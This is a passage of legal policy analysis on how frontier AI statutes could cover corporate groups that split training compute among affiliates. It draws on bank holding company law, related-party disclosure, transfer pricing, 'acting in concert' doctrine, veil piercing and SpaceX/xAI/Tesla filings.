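Most bank supervision tools are designed for an industry that already has a supervisor. A bank needs a charter to open and permission to buy another bank, so its supervisor can ask for an ownership chart before approving either. An AI lab doesn't need a licence to start training a model. New York's AI office is part of a financial regulator that knows how to examine complicated groups, but the law gives the office nothing like the Fed's power to send examiners into every affiliate.

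Bank supervisors also worry about a different kind of harm, which is that losses will spread through a group. Losses add up: if three subsidiaries each lose $1 billion, the group has lost $3 billion. Capability doesn't. A group that trains 20 separate models with 10^25 operations each has used 2×10^26 operations in total, but it may have nothing more dangerous than one of those models. The CFTC's method therefore needs an adjustment for training compute. A law should add up the compute affiliates used to train the same model, including earlier versions of it, rather than all the compute they used in a year.

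With that change, aggregation transfers well to AI. It requires only records of who trained which models, not a charter or resident examiners. These records are less reliable than a bank's accounts, because AI has no equivalent of standard accounting rules or of auditors with decades of practice in applying them. The EU already accepts a 30 percent margin of error in compute estimates, which would be unacceptable in a bank's balance sheet but is tolerable for a model several times over the threshold.

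The attribution rule in section 23A may be the most useful wording to borrow. It classifies a transaction by who benefits, regardless of the formal counterparty. An equivalent AI rule could count computing done for the benefit of L's model as L's own, whether C, another affiliate or an outside contractor did it. L would then be treated as having used all 1.2×10^26 operations, so it would no longer matter that the California and New York thresholds are based on what "the person" has used.

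The percentage limits are a poor fit for frontier AI. A bank that lends $600 million no longer has the money, and the loan stays on its balance sheet until the borrower repays it. L still has its weights after copying them to its sister company P, and the copy need not appear on any balance sheet. A limit of 10 percent would be meaningless, because a tenth of a model's weights is useless and a full copy is as capable as the original. Limits would make more sense for chip time, which two companies can't use at once, but limiting chip time would do little for safety and could stop a lab from borrowing a sister company's chips to test a model.

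Requiring market terms doesn't help much either. A fair price protects a bank's depositors from a bad bargain, but the price P pays for a model doesn't affect how dangerous it is. An unreleased frontier model also has no market price, though chip rental does. The closest AI equivalent of collateral would be a condition on the transfer, such as requiring P's security to match L's.

Section 23A is also based on the assumption that dealings within a group mainly endanger the bank, but in an AI group, some dealings make everyone safer. For example, L might lend P its best security engineers or warn C about a flaw it found in testing. A general restriction on dealings between affiliates would discourage both.

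A parent's duty of support carries over from banking to AI where money can solve the problem. It could stop H from leaving L unable to pay for fines, security or outside evaluations. But while a parent can repair a bank's $2 billion loss by putting in $2 billion, no payment can recall model weights that thieves have copied. An AI lab's parent would have to provide support before an accident, and that support would have to include staff, computing power and access to other affiliates' records.

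Even for banks, scholars disagree about how well group supervision has worked. Omarova and Tahyar note that before the financial crisis most critics thought the Bank Holding Company Act had largely outlived its usefulness. Some thought it was too weak to control the risks of financial conglomerates, while others thought it still restricted innovation too much. After the crisis, Congress extended the same model to other financial companies whose failure could endanger the system.

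Kress wants the largest American branches of foreign banks turned into American subsidiaries, so that one supervisor can see a foreign bank's whole American business. Opponents reply that this would trap money inside national borders and provoke other countries to retaliate. A rule that confined an AI group's chips or weights to one supervised company would face the same objection about trapped resources. The objection would be stronger for weights, because sharing them costs the group almost nothing.

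## What related-party transaction law can reveal about a group

Owners of other businesses, like bank owners, may want to move money from one of their companies to another. Company law, accounting standards and tax law address this through rules on related-party transactions, which are deals between parties whose ties may lead them to accept terms that unrelated parties wouldn't. Because of these rules, some AI companies already publish what they buy from one another.

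Suppose an investor controls company A with a 20 percent stake and owns all of company B. The investor has A pay B $100 million for equipment worth $60 million, which moves $40 million from A to B. The investor bears a fifth of A's loss, or $8 million, but gets all of B's gain, and so makes $32 million at the expense of A's other shareholders. Economists call this tunnelling. A cheap loan to B, a free patent licence or a transfer of A's best engineers can have the same effect.

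An investor who owned both companies outright would gain nothing from the inflated price, except perhaps a lower tax bill or an advantage over A's creditors. Related-party law therefore focuses on companies with outside shareholders and reveals little about a group like H's, where one parent owns everything.

### Disclosure, and what consolidation hides

Under IAS 24, the international accounting standard on related parties, a company must disclose its dealings with its parent, its sister companies, its senior managers and their close relatives. The standard covers transfers of resources or services "regardless of whether a price is charged", and its examples include research and licences. In principle, that includes giving a related party a free copy of a model's weights. The American standard, ASC 850, also covers deals with no assigned price.

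Item 404 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's disclosure rules also requires companies listed in the United States to report any transaction above $120,000 in which a director, a senior executive, a holder of more than 5 percent of the shares or a close relative of one has a material interest. This threshold is very low for computing power. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $120,000 buys about 9×10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the American threshold for a frontier model. It is harder to judge whether a transfer of model weights exceeds $120,000, because a company may provide a copy without an invoice.

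Both accounting standards exempt from disclosure any dealings that disappear when a parent consolidates its accounts. If the lab L pays the chip company C for computing, the parent H's accountants cancel L's cost against C's income. If L gives the sales company P a free copy of its model, there is nothing to cancel. Item 404 doesn't fill this gap, because its list of related persons doesn't include H's subsidiaries.

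The subsidiaries' own accounts seldom help. Most private American companies don't publish accounts. British companies do, but the main domestic standard doesn't require them to disclose dealings with wholly owned members of their group. If H sold 40 percent of C on a stock exchange, C would have to start disclosing its deals with L. If H bought the shares back, the disclosures would stop, even if C and L were working together more closely than before.

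### Approval by people without a stake

Other rules take the decision away from the person with the conflict of interest. Delaware's courts traditionally required a controller that dealt with its own company to prove that both the process and the price were fair. In a 2024 case about Match Group, the state's Supreme Court held that a controller could avoid this fairness review only if both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the other shareholders approved the deal.

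The legislature relaxed this rule in March 2025 by passing SB 21. One of the two approvals is now enough unless the controller is taking the company private, according to Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments*. Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* describes how a shareholder of the energy company Clearway challenged the law in a suit over a $117 million asset purchase involving the company's controller. The Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026. Proper approval of a deal now protects directors, officers and controllers from damages and other remedies, such as an order to undo the deal, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026).

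A committee's papers could be useful to an AI regulator, since they would describe who was supplying what to whom. But the committee decides whether a deal is fair to shareholders, so it could approve the sale of a dangerous model to a company with no security staff if the price was fair. It could also object when a lab lent its safety engineers to a sister company without charge.

A wholly owned subsidiary has no outside shareholders for a committee to protect. In *Anadarko* (1988), Delaware's Supreme Court held that the directors of such a subsidiary should manage it in the interests of its parent. L's directors therefore have no duty under this body of law to ask whether giving the model to P is good for L.

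### Replacing the price

Tax authorities can substitute a different price for the one related companies charge each other. If L overpays an Irish sister company for a licence, profit moves from the United States to a country with a lower tax rate. Section 482 of the US tax code lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recalculate both companies' income as though they were unrelated. Most large economies have similar rules, known as transfer pricing rules.

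Suppose C is abroad and charges L $1 billion for chip time that cost C $1 billion. If independent data centres earn 10 percent on top of their costs, the market price is $1.1 billion, and C's tax authority can tax C on $100 million of profit that C never received. The authority can do the same if C charges nothing.

This works for chip time because companies routinely rent chips to unrelated customers. It works less well for technology that nobody else has bought. In 2010 Facebook gave its Irish subsidiary rights to use its platform outside North America. Facebook valued the rights at $6.3 billion and the IRS valued them at about $20 billion. In 2025 the US Tax Court arrived at roughly $7.8 billion. An unreleased frontier model would be at least as hard to price.

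For AI oversight, the records that groups must keep about their internal transactions are more useful than the prices they charge. Many countries require large multinational groups to keep a "master file", following a standard from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The file includes a chart of the group's companies, a list of important intangible assets with their legal owners, and the main internal agreements on research and licences. A regulator trying to understand H's group would want these documents, but tax authorities keep them confidential. If all of H's companies are American, they can file one federal tax return, which largely removes the tax effect of sales between them.

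### What Elon Musk's companies have disclosed

SpaceX and Tesla provide the most detailed public record of dealings around a frontier lab, SpaceX's xAI. The disclosure rules apply to dealings between the two companies because Musk runs both and owns a large stake in each. They apply whether or not Tesla is an affiliate of xAI, which is debatable.

Before going public in June 2026, SpaceX reported that xAI had bought $191 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2024, $506 million in 2025 and $303 million in the first four months of 2026. Nearly all of this was for Megapacks, the large batteries that xAI uses at its data centres. SpaceX also bought $131 million of Cybertrucks from Tesla in 2025 at the recommended retail price. In January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI. SpaceX then bought xAI, so Tesla received SpaceX shares in March.

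The largest deals involve an investment firm, Valor Equity Partners, whose founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. An xAI subsidiary leases computing equipment from Valor under three agreements signed between October 2025 and April 2026. The payments will total $20.2 billion, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees them. Valor is probably not xAI's affiliate, so the ownership statements required by the frontier AI laws would not reveal that it supplies chips.

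| Resource | What the companies disclosed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Power equipment | $506 million of Megapacks for xAI in 2025 | Which training runs they powered |
| Chips | $20.2 billion of lease payments to Valor, of which xAI's subsidiary had paid $2.8 billion by April 2026 | The number of chips and the operations they performed |
| Software, licences and data | Tesla's total costs under its agreements with xAI, $4.0 million in 2025 | Separate figures for models and data |
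| Staff | $0.3 million to Tesla for consulting and support in 2025 | How many people worked for xAI, and on what |
| Investment | $2 billion from Tesla, agreed in January 2026 | Whether it came with any access to models |

The two sides of a related-party transaction often report different figures. Tesla recorded $430.1 million of revenue from xAI in 2025, $76 million less than xAI's purchases, according to Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, an amended annual report. Timing probably explains the difference. Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026), citing SpaceX's original filing, reports that Tesla's figure for the first two months of 2026 was $78.1 million, while xAI's was only $34 million. Over the full 14 months, the gap shrinks to about $32 million. Outsiders can make this comparison only because both companies have to report.

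Readers can learn little about joint development from prices. SpaceX and Tesla are building Macrohard, a system of AI agents meant to do the work of a software company. According to Electrek, SpaceX disclosed in May that the two companies had not settled the project's financial terms or who would own the intellectual property. SpaceX also did not identify which company would train the models, the fact that matters most for a frontier AI law.

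Some transfers leave no transaction to report. In June 2024 CNBC published details of internal Nvidia emails about 12,000 AI chips reserved for Tesla, which Musk had told Nvidia to send to X first. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to put them. Tesla had given up its place in the queue, which was valuable because chips were scarce, but it hadn't sold X anything. That month Tesla shareholders sued in Delaware, alleging that Musk had also diverted AI staff to xAI.

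A merger can hide even past dealings between the companies. Because Musk controlled SpaceX, xAI and X, SpaceX's accounts combine the three companies' results back to 2023 and leave out everything they charged one another. SpaceX provided no separate accounts for xAI or X, so investors can't find out from its accounts what xAI paid for X's data while the two were sister companies.

In April 2026, when Cursor was still independent, SpaceX disclosed an agreement under which Cursor would help improve SpaceX's Grok models and the two companies might develop new models together. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, so their dealings will also drop out of the consolidated accounts. If SpaceX and Tesla merge, the Megapack sales will drop out too.

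SpaceX's revenue is far above the states' size threshold, so none of these companies needs to hide a transfer to stay below it. The accounting follows ordinary rules that protect investors, who rarely need to know how much one wholly owned company charges another.

### One billion dollars or two

The AI laws' size tests do require someone to decide what to do with those internal charges. Suppose C spends $1 billion on chips and then bills L $1 billion for using them. C has paid $1 billion and L has paid $1 billion, but only $1 billion has left the group. Accountants would calculate

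group spending = sum of each company's spending − payments between them

The table leaves aside P's sales, so the group has no outside customers.

| C charges L | Spending, simple sum | Spending, consolidated | Revenue, simple sum | Revenue, consolidated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 billion | $1 billion | None | None |
| $1 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | None |
| $1.2 billion | $2.2 billion | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | None |

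Neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act specifies which column to use. The U.S. House text defines AI spending as amounts "paid or incurred", which describes C's payment and L's equally well. It covers what a developer and its affiliates "collectively" incurred, but "collectively" is as ambiguous here as in the revenue tests. The better reading is that it means the consolidated figure, because a payment between members of a group isn't spending by the group as a whole.

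In this example, the group meets the federal bill's $1 billion spending test either way, so whether L is a large developer depends on the group's revenue. On consolidated figures, the group has no revenue and L isn't a large developer. If the companies' revenues are simply added together, C's bill to its sister company L takes the group past the $50 million federal threshold and the states' $500 million threshold, and L becomes a large developer. H could avoid this by telling C to stop charging L, so the simple sum would mostly catch groups that hadn't thought to do that.

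Double counting would put a group over the spending threshold if it really spends between $500 million and $1 billion, or over the threshold for the bill's top tier if it really spends between $5 billion and $10 billion. Each extra company in the chain inflates the sum further. If C rented its chips to a service company that billed L for them, the simple sum would be $3 billion.

The price matters even more if C isn't L's affiliate, which is possible under the bill's faulty definition, because then only L's own spending counts. For the same model, L has spent $1 billion if C charges the full cost and nothing if C supplies the chips free. A transfer-pricing rule would fix this by treating L as having paid the market price.

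Consolidation doesn't prevent all double counting. An xAI subsidiary's deals with Valor were sale-and-leasebacks, in which a company sells equipment and rents it back. A regulator who added the original cost of the chips to the later rent would count the same chips twice, even though Valor is outside the group. Adding research budgets to equipment purchases can also count the same spending twice, because research budgets often include a yearly charge for wear on equipment the company has already paid for.

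Old chips create the opposite problem, because the federal test looks back only 36 months, while SpaceX expects its servers to last five or six years. If C bought its chips four years ago and lets L use them free, the purchase no longer counts, and L can train a frontier model on equipment that appears to cost the group almost nothing.

The simplest rule would be to use consolidated figures for both tests and add the market value of older equipment still in use. New York's AI office could probably issue guidance that interprets revenue as consolidated revenue. The federal bill gives the Department of Commerce no clear power to decide how companies calculate the totals.

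### Whether related-party rules work

The broadest evidence comes from *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing* (2008) by Djankov, La Porta and colleagues. They asked lawyers in 72 countries how local law would treat the same imaginary deal, in which a "Mr. James" controls two companies and has one buy used trucks from the other. They then scored each country on its rules for disclosure, approval and shareholder lawsuits. Countries with higher scores tended to have larger stock markets relative to their economies. Buyers there also paid a smaller premium for a controlling stake, which suggests that control offered fewer opportunities to take money from other shareholders. The severity of fines and prison sentences didn't predict the size of the stock market.

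These are correlations, and countries with many shareholders may write better laws to protect them. The result also depends on investors who read disclosures and can sue. L has one shareholder, H, which already knows about the transfers and has no reason to object. The public might object, but it has no standing to sue over the price of a chip lease.

*Ferreting Out Tunneling* (Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan, 2002) looked for hidden transfers within Indian business groups. It estimated how much each company should have earned when conditions in its industry improved. Companies in which the controlling family had only a small financial stake earned less than expected, and some of the missing profit seemed to turn up in companies where the family had a larger stake. Much of it moved through items outside the companies' ordinary trade. Siegel and Choudhury (2012) argued that differences in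 business strategy could explain the pattern instead.

An AI regulator could borrow the method even if the Indian findings are uncertain. If L discovers a better training technique and C's models improve just as much a month later, with no increase in C's computing, the two are probably sharing research. The regulator would then have reason to ask questions, though C might have hired someone who knew the technique or found it independently.

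### A register of transfers

A regulator could avoid much of this guesswork by requiring groups to keep a register of what their companies transfer to one another, measured in physical units instead of dollars. None of the three state laws requires one, and neither does the FRONTIER Act. For the model that L and C trained together, it might contain these entries:

| Resource | Details to record | Example from H's group |
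|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations, dates, stage of training and who directed the job | C performs 4×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning |
| Weights | Model, total operations so far, who may copy or change it, and security conditions | L gives C a model with 8×10^25 operations behind it, and C gives P one with 1.2×10^26 |
| Data | Source, amount, and any model that generated it | P gives L a billion user conversations |
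| Staff | Number, role, access to weights, and who receives their incident reports | L lends C four researchers, who still report to L |

The entries for weights matter most because the total number of training operations stays with the model when it changes hands. When C hands the finished model to P, the register shows that its training took more than 10^26 operations, even though neither L nor C performed that many. The register would also help with distillation, because an entry for training data would identify the larger model that generated it. The law would still have to determine which company is the developer, but the regulator would be aware of the issue.

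The register would need a different threshold for each type of resource. A threshold of 10^24 operations for computing power, which is 1 percent of the American threshold, would leave out small experiments. Any access to a frontier model's weights would need an entry, whatever its price. Engineers may copy a model hundreds of times a day, so the companies should record who has permission to use it rather than every copy. Much of this information already exists in the software that schedules training jobs and controls access to files.

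Both the giver and the receiver should file, as Tesla and xAI in effect do, so that the regulator can compare their accounts. Filing after the event would let L warn C about a security flaw without waiting for permission. The register would have to be confidential, because a public list of who holds unreleased weights would help thieves. Even a complete register would miss informal advice between colleagues, which may be worth more than a month of chip time.

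If only frontier developers had to keep a register, it would have the same weakness as the ownership statements, since H's group could claim to contain no frontier developer. The duty would have to begin earlier, for example when any member of a group trains a model past 10^25 operations or receives one already trained past that point.

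## Rules against artificial splitting and the liability of parent companies

Without a register of transfers between affiliates, an official who suspected that a group had split a training run to stay below 10^26 operations would have to rely on the existing statutes. Until the New York and Illinois laws take effect, only California's attorney general could bring such a case. The official would first have to show that a member of the group is a frontier developer, and then collect the penalty from a company that might have very little money.

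### A group "acting in concert"

An enforcer has the best argument in New York and Illinois, where the definition of a person ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". If the research lab L and the chip company C form such a group, the group is a single person that has used all 1.2×10^26 operations, so it would be a frontier developer even under New York's strict wording.

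The phrase appeared earlier in California's vetoed SB 1047, but AGORA's copy of SB 53 contains no definition of "person". California directs courts to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which helps when a word is ambiguous but can't easily replace a missing definition.

The case for treating L and C as one person is that they have the same owner and followed one plan to build one model, which is acting in concert in ordinary English. Under this reading, a graduate student who fine-tunes a downloaded model would not be grouped with the company that trained it, because the two have no agreement.

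L's lawyers would point to the rest of the list, which includes firms, associations and committees. Courts usually read the last item in a list in light of the others, and nearly everything else on this list is an individual or an organisation that can act in its own name. A large developer must publish its framework on "its internet website", and a set of cooperating companies has no website of its own. The lawyers would add that if a company group were already one person, the legislature would not have needed to count affiliates' revenue.

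The state can answer the point about revenue. The sales company P took no part in the training, so it didn't act in concert with L and C, but its $600 million in revenue still counts because it is an affiliate. The argument from the list is harder to answer, and courts often resolve doubts about a penalty statute in the defendant's favour. The group might also cite the *Copperweld* rule that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire. But the Supreme Court adopted that rule because it saw the two companies as one actor, which is what the state would be trying to prove.

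An enforcer would need to prove that L and C agreed, formally or not, to produce the model together, and that their combined training passed the threshold. Common ownership would not be enough, since sister companies can train models independently. The best evidence would be the same budgets and chip reservations that show what L intended. The enforcer would not have to prove that anyone wanted to avoid the law.

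Other fields of law use similar language:

- American securities law requires investors to disclose a stake above 5 percent. It treats people who combine to buy, hold or sell shares as one person, so that several allies can't each stop at 4.9 percent. Courts accept circumstantial evidence of an informal agreement, but in *CSX v. Children's Investment Fund* (2011) a federal appeals court wanted a specific finding that two hedge funds had combined for one of those purposes.
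- In *Rastelli v. Goodyear* (1992), New York's highest court held that companies making the same product in parallel had not acted in concert for the purposes of accident law. That requires at least a tacit agreement on a common plan.
- Britain's Takeover Code presumes that a parent, its subsidiaries and its sister companies are acting in concert with one another.

The American cases suggest that L and C would qualify if they had combined to train this model, but that merely sharing an office or a security team would not be enough. New York's statute has no presumption like the British one, but the state's AI office could try to add one by regulation. Such a rule would be easier to defend in court than one that simply added up affiliates' compute, because it would interpret words already in the statute.

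Neither statute specifies which member of the group must publish the framework or whether each member owes the whole fine, so winning this argument would leave both questions open. The state would want to include the parent company, H, which approved the plan and paid for it.

### The federal bill's "entity"

The FRONTIER Act gives less guidance. The U.S. House of Representatives' text defines a frontier developer as an "entity" that has trained a frontier model, but doesn't define "entity". Elsewhere the bill refers to "persons or entities", which suggests that an entity is an organisation rather than a human being. Federal law has a default definition of "person" but not of "entity". In its usual legal sense, the word means an organisation with an identity separate from its members, which describes L and C individually but not the two together.

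An enforcer could reply that L and C had created an entity by accident. In most states, two companies that carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership whether or not they meant to, and the partnership is a separate legal entity. The argument would work if L and C shared the profits from the model, but it would probably fail if C only billed L for its work.

### Clauses against avoidance

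As it stood in March 2024, SB 1047 would have made all liable defendants share liability, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The bill would also have required courts to disregard corporate formalities if a company group had arranged its structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties. Affiliates would then have been jointly and severally liable, so the state could have collected the whole penalty from any of them.

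The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) dropped the general rule on shared liability but kept the clause about affiliates. The version that the Legislature passed in August narrowed the clause by requiring that the affiliates themselves had taken the steps to avoid liability and that those steps were the reason the state couldn't collect. The clause would not have applied to a group that had adopted an awkward structure for tax reasons. The governor vetoed the bill, and SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

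The clause wouldn't have solved the problem of a divided training run anyway. It determined who paid for a violation, and there is no violation if neither L nor C is a developer.

New York's legislature also reduced its penalties. The RAISE Act it first passed in 2025 allowed court orders and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The New York State Senate's 2026 rewrite lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The 2025 version covered a person who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models, according to the National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Neither the 2026 rewrite nor the Illinois General Assembly's text has a clause on corporate formalities.

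Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a company generally becomes a gatekeeper if it meets a test of financial size and has a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Act counts all companies under common control as one undertaking, so moving half of a service to a sister company does not help a platform stay below the thresholds. Article 13 also forbids an undertaking to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to avoid the numerical thresholds. If the European Commission suspects this, it can demand information and still designate the company as a gatekeeper.

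Apple hadn't split up a service, but in 2023 it argued that its Safari browser was three browsers, for iPhones, iPads and Macs, and that only the iPhone version was big enough to be regulated. The Commission treated them as one browser because people used them for the same purpose, and it didn't have to prove a motive.

American merger law has a similar rule. Companies must notify the government before large mergers. Under a 1978 regulation, officials must disregard any device that a company uses "for the purpose of avoiding" this duty and apply the law to the substance of the deal.

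All of these clauses depend at least partly on motive, so they would work against a group that moved its reinforcement learning to C the month after a governor signed a frontier AI law. They would have little effect on a group that had kept its chips and its researchers in separate companies for ten years, even though the public would know just as little about its model.

### When a parent pays for its subsidiary

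Without a special clause, an enforcer has to use general company law, which has few rules about groups. Chatman (2021) argues in *Corporate Family Matters* that American corporate law has never developed a statutory scheme that recognises the relationships among companies in a group. Judges have partly filled this gap with a doctrine called piercing the corporate veil, which lets a court make a company's owner pay the company's debts.

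The details vary by state, but a court usually requires proof that the owner dominated the company and used that control to commit fraud or another wrong. Chambers' *Environmental Law 2025* (2025) lists the factors courts consider, including mixing the two companies' money, neglecting board meetings and records, sharing offices and staff, and giving the company too little capital.

Some of these factors would count against H's group. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, L's part of the training alone would cost about $110 million. If L has only $5 million of its own, a judge could reasonably conclude that H never gave L enough money for its business. But H can protect itself by holding proper board meetings and keeping separate accounts, neither of which makes the model safer.

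Courts don't often pierce the corporate veil. *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Thompson 1991) found that they did so in about 40 percent of some 1,600 reported cases. *The Modern Law of Corporate Groups* (Matheson 2009) looked only at parents and subsidiaries and found a rate of about a fifth. These rates are a poor guide to a typical claim, since most disputes settle before a judge writes an opinion, but they don't suggest that a state could count on winning.

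Reaching a sister company is even harder, because C and P don't own L. Some courts allow it when the companies operate as a single enterprise. In *Mortimer v. McCool* (2021), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court accepted that sister companies could sometimes be liable for one another's debts, but it didn't hold the company in that case liable. *Shared Enterprise Liability and Alter Ego Liability In California Law*, a note by the law firm Epps Coulson, describes the case as reexamining the limits of corporate separateness.

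Veil piercing has the same limitation as the SB 1047 clause. It moves an existing debt from L to H, so it can't help if L owes nothing.

### When the parent does the work itself

A parent is also liable for its own actions. The leading case is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), about a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, that had polluted the soil and groundwater. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of CPC International, a food company later renamed Bestfoods. The government wanted the parent to pay for the clean-up under a federal law that holds whoever "operated" such a plant at the time of the pollution liable for it.

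The Supreme Court unanimously held that a parent is not liable merely because it controls its subsidiary. The parent is an operator only if it ran the plant itself, meaning that it must "manage, direct, or conduct operations specifically related to pollution". Supervising the subsidiary's budget and setting general policies don't count, because owners normally do both.

Many managers work for both a parent and its subsidiary. The Court held that judges should normally presume that these managers act for the subsidiary when they run its business. But one CPC employee, who had no job at the subsidiary, had played a conspicuous part in its environmental affairs. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether this made CPC an operator.

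*Bestfoods* interprets a pollution statute, so it doesn't directly govern the frontier AI laws. Its reasoning fits them fairly well, though, because they also attach duties to an activity. Suppose a chief scientist employed only by H designs the whole training run, tells L when to stop and tells C what to do next. H has then arguably trained the model itself and used all 1.2×10^26 operations, just as a lab uses chips it rents. H would then be a frontier developer even in California, where the argument about acting in concert isn't available.

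A group that wants to divide a run needs somebody to coordinate the two stages, and the more closely H does so, the more it looks like the developer. H could reduce this risk by giving its chief scientist a second job at L and a third at C. The state would then have to show, probably from emails and minutes, that the scientist was really acting for H. If L's own staff directed both stages, L would face the same risk.

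H's approval of the plan and the budget wouldn't be enough to make it liable, because *Bestfoods* allows that sort of supervision. A parent that leaves the technical decisions to its subsidiaries is therefore fairly safe from liability.

### What subsidiaries did after *Bestfoods*

The ruling also produced some of the best evidence on how groups respond when a parent's liability shrinks. Before 1998, the federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent had to pay. In some regions, courts could hold a parent liable because it had the power to control its subsidiary, while courts in others already applied a rule close to the one the Supreme Court chose. The decision therefore gave parents new protection in only part of the country.

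In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) used this difference as a natural experiment. Using the toxic emissions that plants reported to a federal register, they compared how emissions changed after the ruling at subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection and at plants the ruling hadn't affected. Emissions from the subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9 percent relative to the other plants.

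Akey and Appel's evidence suggests that the plants' extra pollution came from lower investment in equipment and processes that reduce pollution, not from higher production. The effect also varied with how close a subsidiary was to insolvency, which makes sense because a parent gains most from limited liability when the subsidiary couldn't pay for the damage itself.

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Ringleb and Wiggins studied whether liability leads firms to move dangerous work into small companies, which is closer to what H's group might do. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. This result is less certain than Akey and Appel's, because Ringleb and Wiggins inferred motives from broad industry data and firms had other reasons to use small contractors.

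Both studies support the worry that a group will spend less on safety if its parent can avoid liability. But cleaning up a polluted site can cost tens of millions of dollars, and the penalties under the state AI laws are much smaller. So the pollution results are a better guide to what might happen if the parent of an AI lab expected to escape compensation claims after a disaster than to whether it would avoid a reporting fine.

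### Fines and the assets behind them

Limited liability matters only when a penalty is larger than what the subsidiary owns. Suppose L did all the training itself, so it is clearly a large developer, and has $5 million in assets. It publishes its framework 100 days late.

| Law | Maximum fine | Collectable from L | Maximum as a share of the group's yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $1 million | 0.2% |
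| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | 0.2% |
| New York and Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $3 million | 0.5% |
| FRONTIER Act | $100 million | $5 million | 17% |

The table treats the delay as one violation under the state laws because their main penalty clauses don't count each day separately. The federal bill would count each day, with fines of up to $1 million a day that, unlike the states' main fines, would also apply to small frontier developers. The fine for operating without a current disclosure statement is $1,000 a day in New York and Illinois and would be $10,000 a day under the federal bill.

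L can afford the state fines even with so little money, so the state does not need to pursue H. These fines are weak because they are small for everyone. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its sales rate for the third quarter of 2026.

SB 1047 would have allowed larger penalties. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, its final version set the maximum at 10 percent of the market price of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For H's model, those maximums are about $17 million and $50 million. Both are far more than L could pay, which is presumably why the bill needed a clause on corporate formalities. California had much less need for such a clause once it settled on a $1 million maximum.

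The FRONTIER Act would restore the large fines but not the clause. If H kept few assets in L, 95 percent of the $100 million fine in the table would be uncollectable unless a court pierced the corporate veil or found that H had trained the model itself. L's most valuable asset might be the model, but H could have another company own the weights. If L did own them, the government would be unlikely to want to auction a dangerous model to collect the fine.

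Court orders are a better tool against a poor subsidiary. The federal bill would let the attorney general seek an injunction, and under ordinary federal court rules an injunction also binds anyone who knows about it and is "in active concert or participation" with the defendant. If a court ordered L to publish its framework, H couldn't lawfully help L ignore the order. New York's attorney general can already seek an injunction against a business that repeatedly breaks the law.

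Compensation could be a much bigger liability than any of these fines. L's $5 million would cover half a percent of $1 billion, the state laws' property-damage threshold for a catastrophic risk. The New York and Illinois laws give victims no right to sue for a violation, so victims would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim and then try to hold H liable. New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, so L could blame C.

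## Ways to cover a whole group, and the objections

Most of these gaps come from how the statutes define a developer, so legislatures could close them by amendment. Congress may soon get a chance, since Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reports that the coalition Chamber of Progress wants the Congress that convenes in January to take up the subject. Whoever drafts the next bill has to decide what brings a company under the law and which member of a group must comply with its requirements.

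### Regulating developers instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a frontier AI law should regulate companies rather than the individual models they train. The law would cover any company that met a test, such as one based on yearly spending on AI research, and the company's duties would extend to all its risky activities.

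They think training compute is becoming a worse guide to danger. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to extra computing while answering. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full o1 in both subjects.

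Which computing counts toward the threshold is also open to dispute. Developers often restart a failed run from a saved copy, and a law has to settle whether the wasted computing counts. It might also have to address a model that keeps learning after its release, or a model above the threshold that discovers a better design for a successor below it. If states settle these questions differently, the same model could be a frontier model in one state and not in another. Developers would also have a reason to stop just short of the threshold, and regulators would have a reason to audit training runs, but neither would make anyone safer.

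Some dangers come from a developer's conduct or from a combination of models, rather than from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or hire a saboteur. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models: a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge about biological weapons, and a weak model that has such knowledge. The danger comes from using them together, so a rule about the properties of each model wouldn't cover it. If the lab L had the agent and the chip company C had the other model, a rule applied to each company separately wouldn't cover the combination either.

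Ball and Ramakrishnan use finance as their precedent. The United States regulates banks and insurers largely as institutions but approves medicines one at a time. A pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does next, whereas a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product. Their approach also avoids having to define what counts as a new model, because a developer would report dangerous capabilities at regular intervals and before any decision likely to add a lot of risk.

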